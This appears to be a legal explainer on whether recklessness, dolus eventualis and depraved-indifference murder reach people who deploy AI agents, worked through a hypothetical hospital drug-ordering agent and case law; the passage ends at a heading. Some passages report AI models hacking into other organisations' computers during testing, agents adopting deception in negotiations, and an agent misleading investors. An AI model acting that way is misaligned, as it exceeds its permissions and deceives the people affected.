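# Criminal Recklessness and Conditional Intent for Those Who Deploy AI Agents

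## Degrees of fault between accident and intent

Criminal recklessness is the fault of a person who knows that an act carries a serious risk of harm and goes ahead without good reason. A driver who runs red lights at twice the speed limit and kills someone can go to prison even if he wanted nobody hurt. Common-law countries such as England and the United States treat recklessness as a separate category of fault, below intent and above carelessness. German law has no such category, but its courts cover some of the same cases by extending intent to a person who foresees a possible death and accepts it. Lawyers call this dolus eventualis, and English-language writing on German law often calls it conditional intent.

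An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of an agent that plans a holiday, then books the flights and hotel by itself. Agents that handle drug orders or vehicles can kill people. The company behind such an agent may have known from its own tests that a death was possible, and even roughly how likely it was. Whether anyone there has committed a crime depends a good deal on what degree of fault the law assigns to a person who knew of that risk, wanted no harm, and went ahead.

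### What a prosecutor has to prove

A crime generally combines a forbidden act (actus reus) with a blameworthy state of mind (mens rea), as Foster explains in *Mens Rea* (2021), an overview for the US Congress. In a homicide case, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant's conduct caused the death.

Conduct is usually an act, such as signing a release form. Under the *Model Penal Code*, it can also be a failure to act, but only if the person had a legal duty to act. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. A manager who fails to switch off a faulty system is not guilty of a crime for that alone, unless the manager had a legal duty to switch it off.

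Causation in English law requires that a death would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct and that it was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of that conduct. A defendant can answer that some unconnected event broke the chain between the conduct and the death. The Law Commission suggests that defendants might argue that an AI system's unpredicted output was such an event.

The mental element needs more care because the Code requires the relevant state of mind towards each material element of the offence. A person can therefore act deliberately but be only reckless about the result. Proof that an executive deliberately approved a product launch does not establish the executive's attitude to a customer's death. In homicide, the attitude to the death usually determines how serious the crime is.

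A claimant in a civil suit for damages need only show that the case is more likely true than not, but a prosecutor must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. If an offence requires awareness of a risk, jurors who are sure that the defendant took a terrible risk but only fairly sure that the defendant had noticed it must acquit. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that prosecutors can prove a state of mind by circumstantial as well as direct evidence. Evidence of what the defendant had read, and when, can matter more than what the defendant later remembers.

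A few offences require no guilty mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* describes these "strict liability" offences as mostly concerning dangerous things, such as explosives and toxic substances, whose nature puts people on notice that regulation is likely. For all other offences, the prosecutor must prove some degree of fault, and two scales for ranking those degrees are in wide use.

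### The American ladder and the German one

Suppose a roofer throws old tiles down into an alley and one of them kills a passer-by.

Under the Model Penal Code, the roofer acts purposely if the aim is to hit the passer-by. The roofer acts knowingly if he or she isn't trying to hit anyone but knows that a death is practically certain, perhaps because the alley is packed for a street market. The roofer acts recklessly if he or she knows that people use the alley and "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The roofer acts negligently if he or she never thinks about the alley, and that failure is a gross departure from reasonable care.

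Where an offence requires only recklessness, proof of knowledge or purpose also suffices. The Code's test for knowledge depends on whether it concerns an existing fact or a future result. Awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge, unless the person actually believes the fact to be false. For a future result, the person must be aware that it is practically certain to follow.

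The Code is only a model, and American jurisdictions follow it unevenly. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, reviews twenty-five states whose fault provisions show the Code's influence. In one of them, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* keeps the four levels but uses "intentionally" instead of "purposely". Federal crimes follow no common scheme, and Berris and Foster (2024), in *Components of Federal Criminal Law*, explain that the mental state for each crime depends on context and case law.

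German lawyers divide fault into intent and negligence. Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf (2021), in *Developments in German Criminal Law*, describe intent as a mixture of knowledge and will that takes three forms. In direct intent of the first degree, will dominates because the offender is trying to bring the result about. In direct intent of the second degree, knowledge dominates because the offender foresees the result as almost certain. In the lowest form, dolus eventualis, the offender seriously considers that the result may happen and resigns themselves to it. The German code does not define intent, so this scheme comes from courts and scholars. The *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) does define it, and provides that a person acts wilfully if they regard the result as possible and accept it.

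Two kinds of negligence rank below intent. In conscious negligence, the person foresees that the result is possible but trusts that it will not happen, while in unconscious negligence, the person does not foresee it.

| The roofer's attitude to a death in the alley | Model Penal Code | German law |
|---|---|---|
| Wants it | Purpose | Direct intent, first degree |
| Does not want it, but is practically certain it will happen | Knowledge | Direct intent, second degree |
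| Thinks it may happen and accepts that | Recklessness, if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable | Dolus eventualis |
| Thinks it may happen but trusts that it will not | Recklessness, on the same condition | Conscious negligence |
| Never thinks of it, but should have | Negligence, if the lapse is gross | Unconscious negligence |

The Code and German law more or less agree on the highest and lowest degrees of fault, but they divide the middle differently. A roofer who thinks "if someone gets hit, so be it" and a roofer who thinks "nobody is down there at this hour" are both reckless under the Code, provided the risk was bad enough. In Germany the first has killed intentionally and the second negligently. Davaanyam and colleagues likewise conclude that the Code's definition covers both dolus eventualis and conscious negligence, because it contains no element of will. They see this as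 an advantage, since a court need not establish the offender's attitude to the risk, which is hard to do with any certainty.

Dolus eventualis has the same legal consequences in Germany as any other intent, so it can support a conviction for murder, while under the Code a reckless killing is ordinarily manslaughter. The default rules also differ. If an American statute modelled on the Code does not mention a mental state, recklessness is enough. In Germany and Switzerland the default is intent, and negligence is punishable only where a law expressly provides for it. Germany has an express offence of negligent killing but no general offence of negligently damaging property. A person who foresaw that an AI agent might wreck someone's equipment, but sincerely trusted that it would not, could therefore be criminally liable for the damage in an American state but not in Germany.

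The word "negligence" can mislead, because in the Code it covers only people who failed to notice a risk, while a German lawyer may also apply it to someone who was fully aware of the danger.

Scholars disagree about where recklessness fits among the German degrees of fault, and Finnin (2012) collects their views in *Mental Elements under Article 30 of the Rome Statute*. Kai Ambos puts it between dolus eventualis and conscious negligence. Albin Eser places it closer to conscious negligence because he thinks it lacks any element of will. Elies van Sliedregt calls it broader than dolus eventualis, and Antonio Cassese seems to have treated the two as the same. Finnin thinks recklessness does involve will, but to a lesser degree.

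The most natural reading of the Code's wording is that recklessness spans both German categories, since the definition does not depend on whether the person accepted the outcome. The disagreement probably arises partly because people look for a single scale, although the two systems apply different tests. Recklessness under the Code depends on how large the risk was and whether anything justified it, while the German line between intent and negligence depends on the person's attitude. German lawyers deal with justified risks separately, under doctrines such as permitted risk, which covers dangers the law tolerates because the activity is useful and people take proper precautions. Under the Code, a surgeon who knows that a patient may die on the table is not reckless if the operation is worth the risk, however calmly the surgeon has faced that possibility.

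Recklessness and dolus eventualis are often closer in practice than in theory. A trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote, in a passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, that large-scale killings that would count as reckless murder in the United States would also meet the test for dolus eventualis, but that gross negligence would not.

The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) prepared model laws for countries rebuilding their courts after conflict. Because one code had to serve many countries, the drafters merged some categories of fault. USIP's *Criminal Offense, Criminal Responsibility, and Commission of a Criminal Offense* divides fault into intention, recklessness and negligence. Recklessness covers both dolus eventualis and conscious negligence. The commentary notes that common-law systems define recklessness differently. In some, it depends on what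 the accused actually had in mind. Courts in others have applied an objective test, under which a person can be reckless without having considered the consequences. Civil-law countries also differ. Finnin cites van Sliedregt for the view that France does not treat dolus eventualis as a form of intent.

### Two meanings of conditional intent

"Conditional intent" is a fair translation of *bedingter Vorsatz*, the German name for dolus eventualis. The German broadcaster DW used the phrase when it reported that Germany's Federal Court of Justice had upheld a Berlin street racer's murder conviction. American lawyers use the phrase for something else. The section headed "Conditional intent" in the Hawaii State Legislature's *General Principles of Penal Liability* has nothing to do with accepting a risk.

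In the American sense of the term, a person has conditional intent when they plan to do something if a certain condition is met. A burglar who plans to shoot the householder if the householder wakes up has a conditional intent to kill. Under section 2.02(6) of the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose unless the condition "negatives the harm or evil sought to be prevented". That exception covers someone who takes an umbrella from a stand, intending to keep it only if it is their own, because keeping it would then deprive nobody of their property.

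The leading case is *Holloway v. United States* (1999). François Holloway and an armed accomplice stole cars from their drivers in New York. The accomplice testified that they planned to take the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him trouble. The federal carjacking statute required an "intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* framed the issue as whether a defendant has that intent if he means to cause death or serious harm if that is necessary to steal the car. The Supreme Court held that he does. Owens (2000), in *Holloway v. United States*, summarises the Court's reasoning as a common-sense reading of the statute that included both conditional and unconditional intent. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that in ordinary English people do not "intend" something they hope they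 will never have occasion to do.

In *Holloway*, the plan was to shoot a driver on purpose if he resisted, and the open question was whether one would. A person with dolus eventualis has already decided to act and is uncertain only about the result, which he does not plan to cause. Someone who instructs an AI agent to wipe a hospital's records if the ransom does not arrive by Friday has conditional intent in the American sense. A German court might find dolus eventualis in someone who releases an agent knowing that it may one day wipe the records by mistake, but that person lacks conditional intent in the American sense. Everything that follows concerns dolus eventualis.

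### Whose state of mind

Several parties are usually involved when an AI agent causes harm. The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it to use, and the operator runs or supervises it when the harm occurs. A company can have more than one of these roles or share one with other companies. The Law Commission gives the example of a diagnostic system for a healthcare provider. The provider hires a contractor to adapt another firm's general-purpose model, using training data that the provider and a specialist data company have prepared. A software house may write the program around the model, and the provider's own clinicians then use the system on patients. In this example, several businesses share the role of developer, the provider is the deployer, and the clinicians are the operators. They will not all know the same things about how the system fails.

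The guilt of these people does not depend on what the AI system itself "knew" or "wanted". AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can prosecute one. The Law Commission calls granting them personality a potentially radical option, and thinks current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) sets out an older scheme by the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, which includes a model of "direct liability" with the AI as the offender. According to the paper, assigning a mens rea to a program is much harder than assigning it an act, and the model is most plausible for strict liability offences. Another of Hallevy's models treats the AI like a small child or an animal, as an innocent agent through which the programmer or user commits the crime. This model fits a person who uses a system as a weapon better than one who hopes that nothing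 will go wrong.

Even if a court found that an AI agent had real intentions, it would still have to consider the deployer's state of mind, just as a dog owner's guilt for a fatal bite does not depend on what the dog intended. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin also focus on the people who design, deploy and use these systems. They would go further and hold those people to objective standards such as reasonable care, which do not require proof of a state of mind. That would be a large change for serious crimes, where prosecutors normally have to prove that a person was aware of the relevant facts or risks.

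Finding that person can be difficult. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to its investors unsupervised. The system learns that false statements sell more investments, and starts making them. Misleading investors in this way knowingly or recklessly is an offence in English law. But no employee read the messages, so it may be hard to show that anyone knew any were false. A case based on recklessness may also fail if the risk seemed remote or nobody foresaw it. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) argues more broadly that some AI systems cause harm that is not legally foreseeable.

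That argument is strongest for new kinds of failure and much weaker for those that testers have already counted. With AI, as the Law Commission puts it, "unexpected outcomes are expected". A company can know how many outputs will go wrong even if nobody can say which ones or why.

### The hospital example

In a hypothetical case, a company deploys an AI agent that releases 5,000 high-risk drug orders a year across 40 hospitals. Some orders carry a safety hold, which should stop the drug from going out until someone has resolved a problem. In tests, the agent wrongly overrode a hold in 4 of 10,000 orders. At that rate, it would release two unsafe orders a year. Nurses should catch half of those, and the example assumes that any unsafe order they miss is fatal. The expected result is one death a year, or a risk of 1 in 5,000 per order.

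One expected death a year is an average, so some years would have no deaths and others would have two or three. If the failures are independent of one another, the chance of a year with no deaths is (1 − 1/5,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of at least one death is about 63%.

A safer option is to have a person sign off on the agent's decisions, which would remove 90% of the risk but delay the release by two months. The expected number of deaths would fall to one in ten years, and the chance of any death in a given year would fall to just under 10%.

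An engineer writes all of this in a memo. An executive reads the memo and approves the agent's release without the sign-off. In month five, a patient dies from an order that the agent wrongly released. If the executive had waited the two months, the sign-off would have been in place by then.

A careful ward manager might never see a pattern, because each hospital handles about 125 of these orders a year and could expect one death in 40 years. The executive had the total on paper, which put the chance of a death within the first five months at roughly one in three. These figures rest on only four failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one to about ten in 10,000, but the example takes the measured rate as correct.

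The executive did not want anyone to die, which rules out purpose. A 63% chance is well short of practical certainty, which also rules out knowledge, at least over the first year. But the executive cannot claim to have overlooked the danger. Under the Model Penal Code, that leaves recklessness, if the risk was substantial and unjustified. A German court would have to decide whether the executive accepted that a patient might die or trusted that the nurses would prevent it. The evidence would include a memo predicting that the nurses would miss half of the unsafe orders.

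## The case that recklessness law already reaches those who deploy AI agents

If a prosecutor charges the hospital executive with recklessness, the criminal conduct is approving the release, and the agent's later mistake is only how the harm came about. Only the human's state of mind counts, as with the owner of the dog that bites.

Gervais and Nay apply this argument to AI in *The Phantom Agent*, where they treat the decision to deploy a system as the culpable act. Developers and many users know that AI systems can behave unpredictably, so Gervais and Nay think that releasing a powerful system into a high-risk setting without adequate safeguards may be reckless, even if nobody foresaw the precise harm.

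The wording of the Model Penal Code supports them on that last point. The defendant must disregard a risk that the conduct will result in a death, but the definition does not specify how the death must come about. An executive who knows that an agent sometimes releases the wrong drug cannot escape liability by pointing out that nobody understands why. If anything, unpredictability helps the prosecutor, because a deployer's knowledge that a system does unexpected things bears directly on the danger of giving it control of dangerous drugs anyway.

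The theory also covers a decision to keep a system running. Someone who learns of a fault only after release was not reckless in releasing the system, because recklessness requires awareness at the time of the conduct. But the company continues to supply the service, and a manager who renews it after a near miss does so with new knowledge.

Gervais and Nay also draw on two experiments of their own. In one, AI agents kept pursuing their goals after repeated failures, changing strategy without human correction. In the other, agents negotiating with each other adopted tactics that nobody had specified, including deception. They argue that such findings make it harder for deployers to deny that they were aware of the risks. They suggest that courts may increasingly review high-risk deployments under the recklessness standard and reserve negligence for risks not yet documented.

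The argument is weaker on awareness. Under the Code, the line between recklessness and negligence depends on whether the particular defendant was aware of the risk, however well researchers have documented it. A published experiment proves little about what an executive knew if the executive never read it. One who did read it would have learned that agents are persistent and sometimes deceptive, but not that one is likely to kill a patient. Just Security likewise argues that awareness of generalised risks is unlikely to make a developer criminally liable. In its view, a prosecutor would probably need to prove that the developer had received repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious harm and had chosen not to adopt feasible safeguards. The hospital memo comes close to meeting that standard, but it is only one warning.

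A company might try to protect itself by not testing. Gervais and Nay answer with wilful blindness, the doctrine that treats deliberate avoidance of knowledge as knowledge. They argue that if suitable stress tests exist, failing to run them in a high-risk setting may support an inference that the company was aware of the risk. That seems right only if there is some sign the person responsible suspected what the tests would show, because someone who never thought of the danger is at most negligent. Someone who cancels a test for fear of the result has arguably already consciously disregarded a risk, so the prosecutor may not need to rely on wilful blindness.

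### The calls for prosecution in 2026

The idea reached a wider public in September 2026, after several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reported the views of several lawyers. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, said the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at a software company, offered the analogy of a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, though he was not sure he would call the models tigers.

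Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, was more doubtful. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, refers repeatedly to acting "knowingly" or "intentionally", and nothing indicated that the companies had told their agents to enter anyone else's network.

Raj is probably right about hacking, but his objection does not apply to deaths. One provision of the Act punishes a person who recklessly causes damage, but only if that person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Manslaughter has no equivalent requirement. A company that carelessly deploys an agent may therefore be safer from prosecution if the agent destroys a bank's records than if it kills one of the bank's customers.

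FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the bureau needed to pursue people who had created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", as Tucker reported. Federal reluctance also matters less for deaths, because most homicide prosecutions take place in state courts. The economist Dean Baker looks to the states too. In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* (2026), he argues that existing laws cover the damage AI may cause and that executives should face prison if they push ahead without necessary safeguards. He reasons that drunk drivers are jailed because they greatly increase the chance of an accident, and that AI executives are knowingly endangering others for money.

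Baker's comparison with drunk driving is a poor guide to the law of recklessness, though it has moral force. Drunk driving is a separate offence, so the prosecutor need not prove that the driver noticed any danger. If a drunk driver kills someone, section 2.08 of the Code bars the driver from arguing that he was too drunk to see the risk. No similar rule applies to an executive who was too busy or too optimistic to see it. Baker's analogy is instead an argument for creating an offence of deploying AI without safeguards, which some legislators would also prefer.

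The public debate has also mixed up different standards. The subtitle of Baker's *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (2026), an earlier version of the column, calls for consequences for "criminal negligence", which would not require awareness of the risk. In an October Substack post, Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) called for prosecuting chief executives "when their products break the law". Taken literally, that would make an executive's state of mind irrelevant.

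### The four parts of the test

To establish recklessness under section 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code*, a prosecutor must prove four things: the defendant consciously disregarded a risk, the risk was substantial, it was unjustifiable, and disregarding it was a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct.

A person can consciously disregard a risk without being callous. An executive who worried about patients and then signed the form disregarded the risk as much as one who felt no concern. In the hospital example, conscious disregard is the easiest part to prove because the executive read the memo before approving the release. The executive's best defense is probably that they sincerely thought the estimate, which rested on only four failures, was far too high. That belief would not eliminate all awareness of danger, but it could reduce the risk the executive was aware of.

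Precautions count because they reduce the danger that remains, so the executive could also argue that relying on the nurses meant taking the risk seriously, not disregarding it. But the memo's figure of one death a year already included the nurses' effect on the risk.

The Code does not put a number on a substantial risk. New Jersey Courts' *Reckless Manslaughter*, a model jury instruction, closely repeats the Code's wording, so jurors have to decide for themselves what counts as substantial. In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court held that when a life is at stake, a risk can be substantial even if its probability is well below 50 percent. The defendant, a ski-lift worker, had raced down a slope out of control and killed another skier. Lower courts had thrown out the charge because death had not been more likely than not, and the Supreme Court reinstated it.

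The hospital executive faced either a 1 in 5,000 risk or a 63% risk, depending on whether one counts a single order or a year of them. The yearly figure seems better for this defendant because a single approval covered all 5,000 orders, while the single-order figure seems better for a nurse giving one dose. Still, a company that sells enough ladders can also expect that somebody will eventually die on one, so a high total risk cannot by itself make a seller reckless.

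The requirement that the risk be unjustifiable excludes the ladder case, as it does the surgeon's operation. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* concedes that nobody can define precisely which risks the criminal law will not let a person ignore. Leaving out the sign-off let the hospital executive release the agent two months earlier but added 0.9 expected deaths a year. Whether that was justifiable depends on what the agent replaced and what patients would have lost by waiting.

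The last requirement, gross deviation, keeps ordinary misjudgements out of the criminal courts. Jurors must consider the nature and purpose of the defendant's conduct and the circumstances the defendant knew about, then decide whether the conduct fell far below what a law-abiding person would have done. An executive does not commit a crime merely by taking a risk that careful analysis later shows was slightly unjustified.

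For the hospital executive, gross deviation is probably the hardest part to prove. The memo shows that the executive knew about the risk, how large it was and that there was a safer alternative, but it doesn't cover what other law-abiding executives do. If every competitor released similar agents without a sign-off, the defence would argue that this executive followed industry practice. That is not a complete answer, because a whole industry can be reckless, but it makes it harder to persuade a jury that one member of it deserves prison. In most real cases there would be no such memo, and awareness would be harder to prove than gross deviation.

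### Manslaughter and endangerment

Recklessness is criminal only as part of an offence. Under the Code's homicide provisions, reproduced in H2O's *Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, a person who recklessly causes a death is guilty of manslaughter, a second-degree felony. A person who negligently causes a death is guilty of negligent homicide, a third-degree felony. The Code's ordinary maximum sentences are ten years in prison for a second-degree felony and five years for a third-degree felony. According to *§ 31.10 Criminal Homicide*, the drafters believed that nobody should be guilty of a crime as serious as manslaughter without subjective fault, such as conscious disregard of a risk.

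For manslaughter, the prosecutor must also prove that the executive's approval caused the death. Section 211.2, on recklessly endangering another person, does not require anyone to die or even be hurt. It covers anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Gervais and Nay cite it as an example of criminal law punishing the creation of a risk.

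In principle, then, a prosecutor could charge the hospital executive soon after the agent went live, months before the first patient died. The 37% chance of a year without deaths would be no defence, because the offence is exposing patients to the danger. A near miss, in which a nurse stopped a lethal order in time, could reveal the facts.

Endangerment is only a misdemeanour under the Code, with a maximum of one year in jail, so it is a weak threat to a large company, although a conviction could still end an executive's career. A bigger obstacle is that prosecutors rarely hear about a risk that has not yet hurt anyone, because few of the many warnings in company files reach the police.

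### Homicide without awareness

In *R v G* (2003), English law adopted the requirement that a reckless person be aware of the risk. For the previous two decades, under *Caldwell* (1982), a person could be reckless without ever thinking about a risk, provided it was obvious. The defendants in *R v G*, two boys aged 11 and 12, had lit some newspapers behind a shop and left, assuming the fire would burn itself out. It spread and caused over £1 million of damage. E-Law Resources' *R v G & R* recounts that the House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* and quashed their convictions. The High Court of Australia later summarised the ruling as making foresight of consequences an essential ingredient of recklessness in the offence the boys were charged with.

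Under the new English test, the defendant must be aware of the risk, and it must be unreasonable, in the circumstances known to the defendant, to take it. The test does not require the risk to be substantial or the deviation to be gross, so on paper English recklessness is easier to prove than the American version. But it is less useful against someone who deploys a dangerous agent, because England has no general offence of reckless endangerment.

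When somebody dies, English prosecutors can also charge gross negligence manslaughter, which does not require the defendant to have been aware of the risk. In *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist failed to notice for several minutes that a tube supplying his patient with oxygen had come loose, and the patient died. The House of Lords upheld his conviction. The prosecution had to prove that he owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the death, and that it was bad enough for a jury to consider it criminal.

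*R v Rose* (2017) makes it harder to use this route against an executive who deploys an agent without checking whether it is safe. Honey Rose, an optometrist, failed to examine the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes properly during a routine test. A proper examination would have revealed signs of the fluid build-up in his brain that killed him about five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction. It held that a serious and obvious risk of death had to be reasonably foreseeable from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have learned from a proper examination.

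By analogy, if a deployer skipped the safety tests, an English jury could not convict simply because the tests would have revealed a deadly fault. The prosecutor would have to prove that the danger was already obvious from what the deployer knew, for example that the agent controlled high-risk drugs and had malfunctioned before. Under *Rose*, a deployer can therefore benefit from ignorance, at least in marginal cases, but the hospital executive could not, having had the memo.

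Massachusetts has gone further than England or the Code. In November 1942 a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed nearly 500 people, many of them trapped by locked or hidden emergency exits. Barnett Welansky, who ran the club, was in hospital that night, but a jury convicted him of involuntary manslaughter. The state's highest court upheld the verdict in *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944). The court defined wanton or reckless conduct as intentional conduct involving a high likelihood of substantial harm to others. A defendant too heedless to realise the danger was still guilty if an ordinary person in the same circumstances would have realised it.

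Suppose the hospital executive had received the memo and never opened it. The executive probably could not be convicted of manslaughter under the Code without other evidence of being aware of the risk. A Massachusetts jury could still convict if an ordinary person in the executive's position would have seen how dangerous the release was.

*Welansky* also supports the claim that the exact mechanism of harm does not matter. It was enough that Welansky had disregarded his customers' safety in the event of a fire from any cause. The prosecutor did not have to prove that he had anything to do with starting the fire. The owner of an AI agent that controls something dangerous is in a similar position if the missing safeguard would have worked no matter what triggered the agent's harmful action.

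### The Ford Pinto trial

The best-known American attempt to convict a manufacturer of reckless killing failed. On 10 August 1978 a van hit the back of a 1973 Ford Pinto on a highway in northern Indiana. The car caught fire and its three teenage occupants, Judy, Lyn and Donna Ulrich, died. A grand jury indicted Ford Motor Company on three counts of reckless homicide. No individual faced charges, and the maximum penalty was a $30,000 fine.

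In *Indiana v. Ford Motor Co.* (1980), the prosecution's theory, according to Just Security, was that Ford's executives knew about a flaw in the fuel tank and consciously disregarded the danger to save money. The charge that reached the jury was much narrower. The version of the reckless homicide law that prosecutors relied on had taken effect only 41 days before the crash, and a state may not punish conduct that was lawful at the time. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Ford had recklessly failed to repair the car or warn its owners during those 41 days. Ford had already announced a recall that June, and its lawyers argued that the company had been contacting owners as fast as it could.

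The jury also saw only part of the evidence. The county prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, had collected many internal Ford documents, but the judge largely confined the case to the 1973 model and excluded most of the documents and crash tests relating to earlier Pintos, which were the prosecution's best evidence of what Ford had known and when. Jurors did hear from Harley Copp, a former Ford engineering executive who testified against the company. They also watched films of defence crash tests in which a van hit a Pinto and other cars of the period at about 50 miles an hour. Hospital staff testified that Judy Ulrich said before she died that her car had been stationary, which supported Ford's claim that no comparable small car would have survived the impact.

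The jury acquitted Ford after four days of deliberation. Juries do not give reasons, but either half of the defence could easily have led to that verdict. If other small cars would have burned too, the Pinto was not clearly the cause of the deaths, nor was it far below the standard of the day. If Ford was already recalling the cars, it is hard to call its conduct over those 41 days reckless.

Ford's trial over the Pinto is better evidence of practical obstacles to prosecution than of a high bar for convicting a technology's makers. Just Security takes the acquittal as a sign of that high bar, but the jury never had to decide whether selling the Pinto with that fuel tank was reckless. Cosentino was a part-time prosecutor with a budget of about $20,000, while Ford is thought to have spent more than a million dollars on its defence.

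The hospital case would be easier to prosecute in two respects, because the memo concerned the same agent that killed the patient and the law was in force when the executive approved the release. The ruling on earlier Pintos is more worrying for prosecutors because AI companies replace their models often. A defence lawyer could argue that tests on an earlier version are irrelevant to a death caused by a later one.

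### Whether jurors can apply the test

All of this assumes that jurors can tell recklessness from knowledge and negligence. Francis Shen, Morris Hoffman, Owen Jones, Joshua Greene and René Marois tested that assumption in *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011). They gave online participants short stories in which a man named John harms somebody. In different versions, John acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or without fault. Participants rated how much punishment he deserved in some experiments and identified his state of mind in others.

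Participants were good at recognising purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, even without the Code's definitions. They could not reliably separate knowing conduct from reckless conduct, and even with the definitions they labelled those stories correctly only about half the time or less. A real jury might do better, because participants read brief summaries alone, without lawyers' arguments or other jurors to correct them. But a real jury would also have to work out the defendant's state of mind from conflicting evidence, whereas the researchers told participants what John was thinking.

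This confusion matters little for a manslaughter charge, because proof of knowledge also satisfies a requirement of recklessness. The defendant's awareness of the risk separates manslaughter from negligent homicide, and participants handled negligence fairly well. The confusion becomes dangerous if a prosecutor charges the hospital executive with knowingly killing a patient, which is murder under the Code. Jurors could easily read a memo predicting one death a year and mistake a 63% risk for practical certainty. They would then convict the executive of a first-degree felony instead of a second-degree one.

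## The case for murder liability through extreme indifference to life

Under section 210.2(1)(b) of the Model Penal Code, which Open Casebook's *Homicide* reproduces, it is murder to kill someone "recklessly under circumstances manifesting extreme indifference to the value of human life". A prosecutor can therefore seek a murder conviction without proving that the hospital executive was practically certain somebody would die. The prosecutor must prove extreme indifference as well as ordinary recklessness, but the Code does not define extreme indifference.

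Many states use older names for this crime, such as depraved-heart murder or depraved indifference. According to a textbook chapter, *Murder*, states that divide murder into degrees almost always classify it as second-degree murder. Colorado is an exception, and its statute, also in Open Casebook, makes it first-degree murder to knowingly create a grave risk of death with an attitude of "universal malice" towards human life in general.

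Whether a killing is classed as murder or manslaughter greatly affects the sentence. In California, involuntary manslaughter carries at most four years in prison, while second-degree murder ordinarily carries 15 years to life.

### Russian roulette and dangerous dogs

In February 1945 James Malone, aged 17, suggested a game of "Russian poker" to his friend William Long, aged 13, at a dairy store in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. He held a revolver loaded with one cartridge against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull, and Long died two days later. Malone testified that he had put the cartridge in a chamber where he did not expect it to go off.

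In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania accepted that Malone had not meant to kill his friend but still upheld his conviction for second-degree murder. It described the consequences as "at least sixty per cent certain", presumably because he had pulled the trigger of a five-chamber revolver three times. The court found malice in "an uncalled-for act in callous disregard of its likely harmful effects" and did not require prosecutors to prove a motive.

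The hospital executive took a 63% risk that someone would die within a year, slightly higher than the risk in *Malone*. But whether the risk was "uncalled-for" matters as much as its size. Pointing a loaded gun at a friend benefits nobody, while a system that releases drug orders gets medicine to patients, so *Malone* is a better precedent for risks with no purpose than for useful activities that someone has made too dangerous.

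California's courts focus on what the defendant knew. The state's murder statute refers to "an abandoned and malignant heart", which judges have developed over decades into a test jurors can use, called implied malice. In *People v. Watson* (1981), a drunk driver ran a red light, skidded to a stop to avoid a car, then sped off again and hit another, killing a woman and her six-year-old daughter. The Supreme Court of California let prosecutors try him for murder. The near miss counted against him because it suggested that he knew how dangerous his driving was. Alexi's *What is the test for "implied malice" in a murder case?* reproduces a later appeal that quotes *Watson* for the rule that the defendant must have "actually appreciated the risk".

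The issue in *The People v. Marjorie Knoller* (2007) was how much risk the defendant has to appreciate. Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, kept two Presa Canario dogs in a sixth-floor apartment in San Francisco. The dogs weighed 130 and 150 pounds when the couple got them. A veterinarian had warned Knoller in writing that the dogs had no training and would be a liability in any household. Over the following months, the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs about 30 times. In January 2001, one of them killed a neighbour, Diane Whipple, in the hallway while Knoller was with it. Knoller called the attack "a totally bizarre event" that nobody could have anticipated.

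A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder. The trial judge ordered a new trial on that count because he did not believe she had known that death was highly probable. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that knowing of a risk of serious injury was enough. The Supreme Court of California rejected both tests. It held that implied malice requires the defendant to have known that the conduct endangered someone else's life, and no more than that. It sent the case back, and in 2008 a different judge reinstated the murder conviction. Knoller received 15 years to life.

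The ruling ought to worry anyone who deploys a dangerous AI agent in California. A defendant can be liable for murder without thinking that a death is likely, and a harmful event can be unsurprising even if its details seem bizarre. Knoller could not predict when a dog would attack or whom, but she had seen enough of the two dogs to know how they behaved. The act must still be objectively dangerous to life, so knowledge of a remote risk is not enough.

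Noel's case is more encouraging for executives. He was not in the hallway that day, and prosecutors charged him only with involuntary manslaughter and keeping a dangerous animal. The trial judge thought him more culpable than his wife, but the Supreme Court of California said prosecutors could reasonably bring the more serious charge against her as the person immediately responsible for the death, since she had taken an unmuzzled dog through the building knowing she could not control it. An executive who approves an agent's release is usually at least as far removed from any death the agent causes as Noel was from this one.

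### New York's search for a depraved mind

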